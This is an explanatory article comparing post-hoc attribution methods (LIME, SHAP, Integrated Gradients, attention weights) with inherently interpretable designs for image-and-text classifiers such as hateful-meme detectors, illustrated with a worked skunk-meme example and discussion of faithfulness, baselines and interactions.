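# Explaining image-and-text classifiers: attribution after the fact compared with models built from explicit steps

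## What does it mean to explain a classifier that reads images and text?

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that takes two or more kinds of input, here an image and a piece of text, and outputs one label from a fixed set. Researchers have built such models to flag hateful memes, to catch news posts whose photograph does not support the claim beside it, and to predict from a chest X-ray and a radiologist's report whether a patient has COVID-19. Most of these models are black boxes, meaning that even a person who can see every number inside the model cannot follow how it arrived at a label. Researchers try to explain the outputs in two ways. One leaves the model as it is and highlights the words and image regions that seem to have driven its output. The other builds the model so that the output comes from steps a person can read. Either kind of explanation can look very good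 and still be wrong.

### The parts of the classifier

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design in *CAuSE* and report that production systems use it. An encoder E turns the text t and the image v into one list of numbers, c = E(t, v). A small network called the head turns c into one score per label. The softmax function then converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one.

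The encoder usually has separate parts for the picture and the words. The notation here follows Sharma and Patil (2026), who tested 675 combinations of interchangeable parts and datasets in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*. An image encoder maps the picture to a vector z_img, and a text encoder maps the words to a vector z_text. Both encoders are pretrained on large datasets. The vectors usually contain hundreds of unnamed numbers, so this is where a person has trouble following what the model is doing. Fusion then combines information from the image and the text. In what Sharma and Patil call early fusion, the model joins the vectors end to end, [z_img; z_text], and the head works on the whole list. In their late fusion, one classifier scores the image alone, another scores the text alone, and a final classifier receives only the two sets of label probabilities.

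Researchers use the terms "early", "middle" and "late" fusion differently. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) use "middle" for models that join image and text features end to end in one list. They reserve "early" for models such as VisualBERT, which pass words and image regions through the same layers, and their "late" fusion averages the scores of two separate models. *Exploring Fusion Strategies for Multimodal Vision-Language Systems* (2025) uses "early" for another design, in which two networks run separately for six layers and then share a few. Anyone comparing results has to check what each model joins and at what stage.

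The choice of fusion method affects accuracy only a little. In Sharma and Patil's experiments, early fusion did best, with 76.0% precision averaged over the labels, against 74.2% and 74.1% for the alternatives. Changing the fusion method moved the result by about 1.9 points, while changing the image encoder moved it by about 7.5. The fusion method matters much more for explanation. If a model averages a score for the picture and a score for the caption, readers can see how much each contributed, but they can't separate the contributions this way once words and image regions have mixed through a dozen layers.

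### The skunk and the roses

The caption "love the way you smell today" is kind beside a picture of roses and mean beside a picture of a skunk. Kiela and colleagues, then at Facebook AI, used this example to introduce Hateful Memes, a dataset of 10,000 memes labeled hateful or not hateful. They made up the skunk meme, which is not in the dataset, because printing real hate speech prominently in a paper would have been distasteful. The meme is mean but not hateful by their definition, which requires an attack on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or disability.

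The dataset is useful here because of how it was built. Annotators recreated memes from public social media groups using licensed stock photographs, and other annotators rated the results. For each meme rated hateful, annotators looked for a benign confounder, which is the smallest replacement of the image alone or the text alone that makes the meme harmless. An image confounder would replace the skunk with roses, and a text confounder would keep the skunk but change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell".

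A model that receives only text gets identical input for the skunk meme and the roses meme, so it must give both the same label and get one wrong. A model that receives only images likewise can't distinguish the two skunk memes. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of image and text, and another 40% are confounders, split evenly between the two kinds. The rest are easier to classify, with 10% hateful through one input alone, nearly always the text, and 10% ordinary harmless memes.

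The first results were roughly as expected from the design. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. A text-only model reached 62.8%, and image-only models stayed below 53%. Averaging the two kinds of score gave 63.2%, hardly better than text alone. The best model that combined words and image regions reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. Models have improved since. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.80 for a multimodal model, compared with 0.53 for the best single-input model. Macro-F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

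*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) still describes Hateful Memes as the most widely used multimodal benchmark in this area, and identifies two families of model now tested on it. Some researchers add custom fusion to encoders pretrained to match pictures with captions. Others fine-tune a large vision-language model, which normally generates text, to output a label.

### Two approaches

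The first approach produces a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure analyzes a classifier that was trained with no thought of explaining it. The result is usually an attribution, a score for each word or image region that is meant to measure how much it contributed to the output, displayed as colored highlights. Well-known tools include LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, ran Integrated Gradients on a VisualBERT model trained on Hateful Memes. The model had marked a harmless meme as hateful. It showed a woman and the words "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". The highlights fell on "dishwasher" and "sandwich". From these, and from the model's internal links between those words and the region showing the woman, the researchers inferred that the model had probably learned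 to treat such keywords beside pictures of women as hateful. People want attribution tools to reveal likely faults like this one without requiring changes to the model.

The second approach makes the explanation part of the computation. An inherently explainable model, such as a decision tree, reaches its prediction through intermediate steps that people can read. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first scores named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores. For the skunk meme, the steps might be "the animal shown smells bad: 0.97" and "the caption praises someone's smell: 0.94", followed by a rule that combines the two into "mean". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the case for each approach. Supporters of built-in steps hold that only a model designed for explanation can have a trustworthy one, and that the design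 need not reduce accuracy. Supporters of post-hoc tools hold that black boxes can be explained, with difficulty, and that tools for general-purpose models will be more useful because industry prefers those models. Most work so far has been post-hoc. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models, some of them text-only, and found only a handful with built-in explanations.

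### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the prediction is right or the explanation is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a faithful attribution as one that reports what the model does rather than what a human would do with the same input.

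Take three imaginary classifiers, all of which correctly label the skunk meme "mean".

| What the classifier responds to | Skunk, "love the way you smell today" | Roses, same caption | Skunk, "skunks have a very particular smell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skunk and the remark about smell together | mean | harmless | harmless |
| The opening words "love the way", whatever the picture | mean | mean | harmless |
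| The skunk, whatever the caption | mean | harmless | mean |

Suppose that an explanation tool highlights "smell" in all three cases. Most readers would be satisfied, because the joke depends on that word, and a tool trained on the words human annotators point to would highlight it too. For the first classifier, the highlight is partly right, but it leaves out that "smell" matters only because of the skunk. For the second, it is wrong, because "love the way you look today" would get the same label. For the third, the whole caption is irrelevant. The highlight looks the same in all three cases, but a reader can tell them apart by changing the meme and running the classifier again.

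Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment at all, because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation as a true account of the model. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

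Experiments show that in real models, too, one of the two qualities can be present without the other, though the cleanest evidence so far comes from models with a single kind of input. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. They planted shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data without being a good reason for it, such as a colored square in the corner. Some models had extra training to make their highlights fall on the garment. This raised the share of highlighting in the right place by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the garment removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. In text-only models that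 detect media bias, *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relation between how well highlights matched human ones and a measure of faithfulness based on the models' internal circuits. Some of the models with the most human-like highlights scored poorly on faithfulness.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people will find inputs on which any given method fails. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. That is sensible, but it requires a measure, and the measures in use conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which two of them rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

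### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more exact definition of faithfulness. The paper is from Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, a text model with built-in concepts. Its definition is relative to a stated set of interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an intermediate step, and has two conditions.

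The first is agreement, which means that the explanation must correctly predict the effects of the interventions. Let Δ be the change in a label's score when the model is run again after an intervention, and let Δ̂ be the change predicted from the explanation alone. Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Suppose a tool attributes 2.0 points of the score for "mean" to the word "smell", and the tolerance is 0.5. Replacing "smell" with a neutral stand-in should then lower the score by between 1.5 and 2.5 points. If the score falls by only 0.1, the explanation fails, even if highlighting "smell" looked natural. The stated set of interventions matters because attributions that correctly predict the effect of removing one word may be wrong about the effect of removing two words together, or a word and the skunk.

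The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the kind of change the test makes. Most classifiers are never trained on captions with a word missing or images with a gray rectangle where the animal was. Such an input may well change the score, but the change could reflect the strangeness of the input and have little to do with the missing word. Without validity, even a drop of exactly 2.0 points would prove little. Benign confounders largely avoid this problem, since a meme with roses in place of the skunk is still an ordinary meme. However, swapping the picture tests the role of the whole picture and doesn't show which word of the caption mattered.

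Guide Labs developed these conditions for text models and uses them in its paper to argue for its own design. But nothing in the definitions is specific to text, and accepting them doesn't require accepting that design. They do not rule out highlights, either. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs concede that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but object that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. If training regularly hides parts of the input, removing a word becomes a valid test of its importance, and they count such a model as inherently interpretable with respect to its input attributions. The two approaches are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

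It also limits what "inherently explainable" can mean. The Guide Labs definition covers particular questions about particular variables, and the paper explicitly disclaims any guarantee about every neuron. In the imaginary concept model above, a person can check how "smells bad: 0.97" and "praises someone's smell: 0.94" combine into "mean". But how the image encoder got from pixels to 0.97 is as obscure as in any other network, and the number might partly reflect something the concept's name leaves out, such as a forest in the background. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that models described as inherently interpretable should face the same tests as post-hoc tools.

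## How do attribution tools decide which words to highlight?

The obvious way to test whether a word matters is to remove it and run the classifier again. In the skunk meme, a classifier's score for "mean" might depend on both the word "smell" and the image region that shows the skunk.

| "smell" | Skunk | Score for "mean" |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 |
| kept | removed | 0.1 |
| removed | kept | 0.1 |
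| removed | removed | 0.1 |

Removing the word lowers the score by 0.8, and so does removing the skunk. Researchers call this test leave-one-out, or occlusion when they cover part of an image. Both numbers are correct, but they can't be shares of the output, because they add up to 1.6 while the score rises by only 0.8 between the empty meme and the complete one. The test can also understate a word's importance. If a caption contained two rude words and either was enough for the label, removing them one at a time would make both look irrelevant.

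LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients run the classifier on many altered versions of an input and reduce the results to one number for each part of the input. They differ in which versions they use and how they combine the results.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A classifier may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave fairly simply around one input. LIME therefore fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior in that neighborhood:

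1. Divide the input into n parts that a person can recognize. In text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. A removed superpixel turns gray. In the text version that *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes, a marker for an unknown word takes the place of a removed word.
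3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score f(z). Here z is a list of ones and zeros, with zᵢ = 1 if the copy keeps part i and zᵢ = 0 if it doesn't.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input. Copies that resemble the original count for more, and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Find the linear model that best matches the recorded scores.

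The linear model has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

and LIME chooses the φs to minimize the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))². The value φᵢ is the attribution for part i, and it determines the color of the highlight. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a handful of parts, ten in most of their simulated tests, and fitted the model to those alone.

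The skunk meme has only four versions to test. If all four count equally, the best fit is g = −0.1 + 0.4w + 0.4s, where w stands for the word and s for the skunk. This fit predicts 0.7 for the complete meme, but the classifier's score is 0.9. When one part is missing, it predicts 0.3, but the classifier's score is 0.1. For the empty meme it predicts −0.1, which isn't a possible probability. A sum of separate contributions can't express "both are needed", so the regression spreads the error evenly across the four versions. Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested showing users a measure of how well the linear model fits. Here the model accounts for two thirds of the variation in the scores, which a reader can't tell from the highlights alone.

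The attributions of 0.4 also depend on weighting the versions equally. If the kernel is so narrow that the empty meme has almost no weight, the linear model can match the other three scores exactly, and both attributions become 0.8, as in the leave-one-out test. This change comes entirely from the user's choice of what counts as "near" the meme, since the classifier is the same.

LIME's highlights also depend on which masked versions it happens to sample. Suppose that, in the small example, the sample left out the version with the word but no skunk. A linear model would then match the remaining three scores perfectly by giving "smell" 0.8 and the skunk 0. The user would see only the word highlighted and have no reason to look at the picture. A large sample would not miss one version out of four, but a meme with 10 words and 20 image regions has over a billion possible masked versions, and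 LIME tests a few thousand. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty, which enters while LIME fits its linear model.

The effect of the settings depends on the classifier. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) examined linear classifiers, the easiest case for LIME, and found that widening the kernel changed the explanations very little. With few samples, however, the attributions were smaller than the theory predicted, possibly because the standard software penalizes large values. Using more samples helps but takes longer. In 2016, explaining a text classifier with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes.

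### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the classifier's score. The method starts with an empty input, adds the parts one at a time, and credits each part with the change in the score when it is added. This credit depends on the order in which the parts are added, so the method averages it over every possible order.

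Two parts can be added in two orders. If "smell" is added first, the score stays at 0.1, so the word gets no credit. Adding the skunk then raises the score to 0.9, so the skunk gets 0.8. If the skunk is added first, it gets no credit and the word gets 0.8. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.4.

The general formula groups together all the orders in which the same set of parts S comes before part i:

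φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the change in score when i is added to S.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score for the whole input x and the score for the baseline x′, which is the stand-in for an input with its parts missing:

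φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

In this example, the attributions add up to the change in the model's output: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9 − 0.1. This property is called completeness, or "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee's terms. They proved that among explanations with LIME's linear form, only Shapley values have completeness and two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a part already absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination, the part's attribution does not fall. Ribeiro and colleagues' original version of LIME does not guarantee all three properties, because they chose its kernel and penalty by judgment.

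Completeness puts attributions in the same units as the score, so a reader can attribute, say, half the rise in the score to one word. It fixes only the total, so a rise of 0.8 could be split into 0.8 and 0, or into 5 and −4.2. It also doesn't make attributions a reliable guide to how a model will respond to changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for reasonably flexible models, methods that combine completeness with another property called linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting those responses.

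Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of parts, which is the same billion versions as before for a meme with 30 parts. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different settings. It drops the penalty on complicated explanations and gives a version that keeps k of the n parts the weight

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. If one could fit all the versions, the regression would yield the Shapley values exactly. In practice Kernel SHAP fits a sample and yields an estimate.

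SHAP's weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces its linear model to match the classifier on the empty input and the complete one. For the skunk meme, that linear model is g = 0.1 + 0.4w + 0.4s. SHAP and equally weighted LIME give the same two attributions but make different errors. SHAP's model matches the classifier on the complete meme, but when one part is missing it predicts 0.5, while the classifier's score is 0.1. Someone who took the attribution of 0.4 for "smell" to mean that deleting the word would lower the score by 0.4 would be wrong, because the score would fall by 0.8.

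"Missing" can also be defined in more than one way. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a set of parts as the classifier's average score over inputs that contain those parts. That average is hard to compute, so the usual approximation replaces the missing parts with material from unrelated examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two versions can differ whenever the parts of an input tend to occur together, as pictures and captions do. Suppose that skunk memes are rare but that half of them contain the word "smell". Averaged over real skunk memes, the skunk alone would score 0.5, and the Shapley values would be 0.6 for the skunk and 0.2 for the word. Using unrelated captions instead would return both values to 0.4.

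### Integrated Gradients

LIME and SHAP use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Someone with access to its internals can also use gradients. The gradient for an input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes very slightly. Neural-network software computes the gradients for all the inputs in a single backward pass through the network, so the attribution method that needs the least computation is to highlight the inputs with large gradients.

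*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example of how gradient attribution fails. A network has one input, x, and the output f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output depends only on x. The outputs of trained classifiers often flatten out in this way when confidence is high.

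Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts at a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input to the network changes from the baseline to x. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in input i. In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the change is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1. In practice, the software averages the gradients at separate points along the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough.

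To compute gradients for the skunk meme, we also have to assume scores for memes whose parts are only partly present. Let w and s take any value between 0 and 1, and let the score be f = 0.1 + 0.8ws, which agrees with all four rows of the table. On the straight line from the empty meme to the complete one, w = s = α, so the gradient for the word is 0.8s = 0.8α, which averages 0.4 along the line. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the skunk. The plain gradient at the complete meme is 0.8 for each.

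The two attributions again add up to 0.8, and Integrated Gradients has completeness in general. At each point on the path, the score's rate of change is the sum of the contributions from the separate inputs. Adding up that rate over the whole path gives the total change. This provides a practical check, because if the attributions don't add up to roughly the change in score, the software took too few steps.

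A real classifier receives the word "smell" as a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, with no single number for how much of the word is present. Integrated Gradients gradually changes the baseline's vector into the word's vector, attributes part of the classifier's score to each number, and adds these parts to get a score for the word. The vectors in between don't correspond to any word.

Integrated Gradients depends on the classifier's behavior in that in-between region, so its agreement with SHAP on the skunk meme was partly luck. The function f = 0.1 + 0.8w²s fits the table equally well, but Integrated Gradients would then give the word 0.53 and the skunk 0.27. The Shapley values would still be 0.4 each, since they use only the four versions in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, give a starker example, a function that outputs the smaller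 of two numbers. For the inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because only that number limits the output. The Shapley method splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

### The choice of baseline

If the starting point is the roses meme instead of an empty meme, the caption is the same and the score starts at 0.1. Only the picture changes between the roses meme and the skunk meme, so Integrated Gradients gives the skunk 0.8 and the word 0. If the starting point is the skunk with the caption "love the way you look today", the word gets 0.8 and the skunk 0. Only the starting point differs between these cases, and every pair of numbers satisfies completeness.

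Each of these answers is correct for its baseline. The skunk makes the whole difference when the baseline is the roses meme, but both parts are needed when the baseline is a blank. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* works through the same arithmetic with a product of two numbers and concludes that an attribution means something only relative to its baseline. Highlights shown without their baseline are therefore incomplete, and most readers wouldn't think to ask what it was.

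Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no meaningful content. They use a black image for pictures and vectors of zeros for text. A black baseline is a poor choice when black is informative, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, and that pixel gets no credit however much the classifier relies on it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected a black baseline for skin-cancer images because dark color is strongly associated with melanoma, and the lesion would have received zero importance. Similarly, in a picture of a skunk, a black baseline would make the highlights favor the white stripes over the black fur, and a white baseline would do the reverse.

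Blurred images, random noise and average images are also common baselines. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports that black, white, blurred and random baselines often produce inconsistent explanations. A variant called Expected Gradients averages the results over many baselines. This makes the explanation depend less on any one baseline, but it gives unsuitable baselines as much weight as good ones.

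In some settings, the choice of baseline makes little difference. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) used Integrated Gradients inside image classifiers to measure how much a concept contributed to a label, and compared all-zero, average and random-noise baselines. The ranking of images by the concept's contribution stayed largely the same. However, the ranking could stay the same even if the highlights within an image changed visibly, so it is sensible to try several baselines on the classifier in question and compare the highlights.

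For a meme, the user has to choose one baseline for the picture and another for the words. A gray rectangle captioned with a row of mask tokens would fail the validity condition for most classifiers because their training data included no such memes.

### Dividing up the picture

Captions are already divided into words, but someone has to decide how to divide a picture into regions. Suppose the software cuts the skunk in two, and the classifier needs both halves as well as the word "smell". The three parts are equally necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 0.27. Dividing the skunk has reduced the attribution for "smell" by a third. If instead either half is enough for the classifier to recognize the animal, the word's value rises to 0.53 and each half gets 0.13.

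Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *Less is More* that methods that mask a grid of squares also lose detail when the squares are too big. But smaller regions create more combinations to sample. Chen and colleagues also try regions from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, so that a region is more likely to contain a whole skunk than a strip of fur and grass.

Some of a classifier's reasons don't correspond to any region of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so no selection of superpixels can express it.

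### Attention weights

Many classifiers compute something that looks like an attribution while they run. An attention layer assigns each word a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the word vectors. Displaying the weights as highlights takes almost no extra work, and many papers have done so.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in models that read only text, mainly recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and substituting very different weights should change the output. The results mostly contradicted both expectations. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged about 0.4 on sentences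 from movie reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For one scathing review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave almost the same score.

The recurrent network may be part of the problem, because the vector for "was" already contains information from the surrounding words when the network computes attention. In simpler models that process each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was much higher, between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks.

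Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted these weights into a finished network, one input at a time, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible. They managed to train complete models that made similar predictions with different attention, though these alternative weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's substitutes had. They then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. On movie reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. On hospital records of anemia, however, the alternative weights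 did as well as the originals. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights was almost as accurate as one with learned attention, so there was little for attention to explain.

The reply shows that attention often contains information about which words are useful. It doesn't show that a weight measures how much a word changed the output, which is how people read a highlight. Attention weights have no sign, so they can't distinguish a word that pushed the score toward "mean" from one that pushed it toward "harmless". They also lack completeness, because they add up to 1 whether the score is 0.9 or 0.1. The transformers behind most image-and-text classifiers compute many sets of weights in many layers, and a method called attention rollout multiplies these together to get one weight per input part. The 2019 experiments didn't cover such models, but the weights in these models also lack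 a sign and completeness.

### Why the tools disagree

The table collects the answers for the skunk meme. The classifier is the same in every row, with the score 0.1 + 0.8ws.

| Method and setting | "smell" | Skunk | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0.8 | fall in the score when only this part is missing |
| Plain gradient | 0.8 | 0.8 | rate of change in the score for a tiny change to this part |
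| LIME, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | this part's coefficient in the best linear fit to all four versions |
| LIME, empty meme ignored | 0.8 | 0.8 | the same, fitted only to versions close to the meme |
| SHAP, empty baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 | average rise when this part arrives, over all orders |
| Integrated Gradients, empty baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 | this part's share of the rise on the way from a blank |
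| Integrated Gradients, roses baseline | 0 | 0.8 | this part's share of the rise on the way from the roses meme |

Attribution tools disagree more sharply on real classifiers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a movie review that BERT, a widely used text model, had classified by sentiment. The word "eastwood" ranked highest in importance by gradient size, lowest by LIME and by gradient multiplied by input, and somewhere in the middle by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names would find evidence for or against this, depending on the tool.

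The rankings differ partly because importance is defined differently in each method. The size of a gradient has no sign, so a word that counts strongly against the label can come first when words are ranked by gradient size and last when they are ranked from positive to negative. A single method can also be configured in many ways. Bastings and colleagues tested eight configurations of Integrated Gradients, varying the baseline, the number of steps and whether they attributed the probability or the raw score it is computed from.

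*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey argues that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model. The table supports this, but a person looking at the highlights usually has one question in mind and has not been told which question the tool answers. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a word were deleted can test this directly by deleting it and running the classifier again.

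### The case for using them anyway

These tools are popular for practical reasons. They work on classifiers that already exist. LIME and Kernel SHAP only require submitting inputs and reading the scores, so an outsider can apply them to a commercial service without seeing the code. Integrated Gradients needs access to the network but no changes to it. Because the explanation comes after the prediction, it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. Trying one of these tools takes minutes or hours, while building a new classifier with readable steps may take months, and the result could be worse.

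Attribution tools can also reveal faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on test data. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on newly collected web pages. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the new pages (69.0%). Most crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers chose the second, which they would have rejected on test accuracy alone.

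In an experiment with images, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Reliance on snow is a very easy fault to spot, since snow fills a visible part of the picture and affects the prediction on its own.

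Researchers still use the same tools on newer detectors. In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) applied SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients to text-only classifiers trained on about 45,000 news articles. They recommend SHAP for detail, LIME for simplicity and Integrated Gradients for efficiency with convolutional networks, but report that the computation required and sensitivity to settings remain problems. They also describe explanation of text and images together as underdeveloped. All the genuine articles in their dataset came from Reuters and the fake ones from other sites, so a classifier could do well by learning Reuters' house style. Word highlights can reveal this kind of fault.

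In principle, LIME or SHAP can be applied to a meme by putting the words and image regions in one list and masking items from both. Recent work on models that handle several kinds of input has concentrated on making the search through image regions more efficient. Chen and colleagues' method, LIMA, ranks regions by repeatedly adding the one that most improves a combined measure of the model's response, rather than by fitting a linear model. It also identifies unimportant regions along the way. They tested it on eight large models, including CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and ImageBind, which also handles sound. On a test that restores regions in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's confidence recovers, LIMA scored 36.3% better on average than earlier methods. The datasets contained photographs, faces, medical images and sounds, but no captioned memes. Chen and colleagues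 also found that accurate attribution is harder for larger models and for wrong predictions, because the effect of one region then depends in more complex ways on which others are present.

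## What do highlights miss when image and text work together?

The skunk classifier scores a meme 0.9 for "mean" when it contains both the word "smell" and the skunk, and 0.1 otherwise. Other classifiers could give the complete meme the same 0.9 for different reasons. One might start at 0.1 and add 0.4 for the word and 0.4 for the skunk. Another might give 0.9 whenever it finds at least one of them.

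| Classifier | Neither | Only "smell" | Only the skunk | Both | Shapley values | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Adds | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 |
| Needs either | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.8 |

SHAP splits the rise of 0.8 equally between image and caption in all three cases, so the highlights are identical. If the same caption appeared beside a picture of roses, the three scores would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but a content moderator couldn't tell from the highlights which one to expect.

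The interaction term in the last column does separate the classifiers:

interaction = f(both) − f(word) − f(image) + f(neither)

The skunk adds f(both) − f(word) when the word is present and f(image) − f(neither) when it isn't. The interaction term is the first effect minus the second. It is zero if the skunk adds the same amount either way, positive if it adds more when the word is present, and negative if it adds less, as when one part makes the other redundant.

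Calculating the term for one word-region pair takes four runs of the classifier, but a meme with 10 words and 20 image regions has 200 such pairs, too many to highlight at once. The term also depends on the baseline, as attributions do. If benign confounders are the baseline, all four versions can be plausible memes.

Leave-one-out takes less computation and can also help detect interaction. Removing the word from the complete meme lowers the score by 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in the three classifiers. A large gap between this drop and the word's Shapley value suggests interaction.

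### How much of the credit goes to the text?

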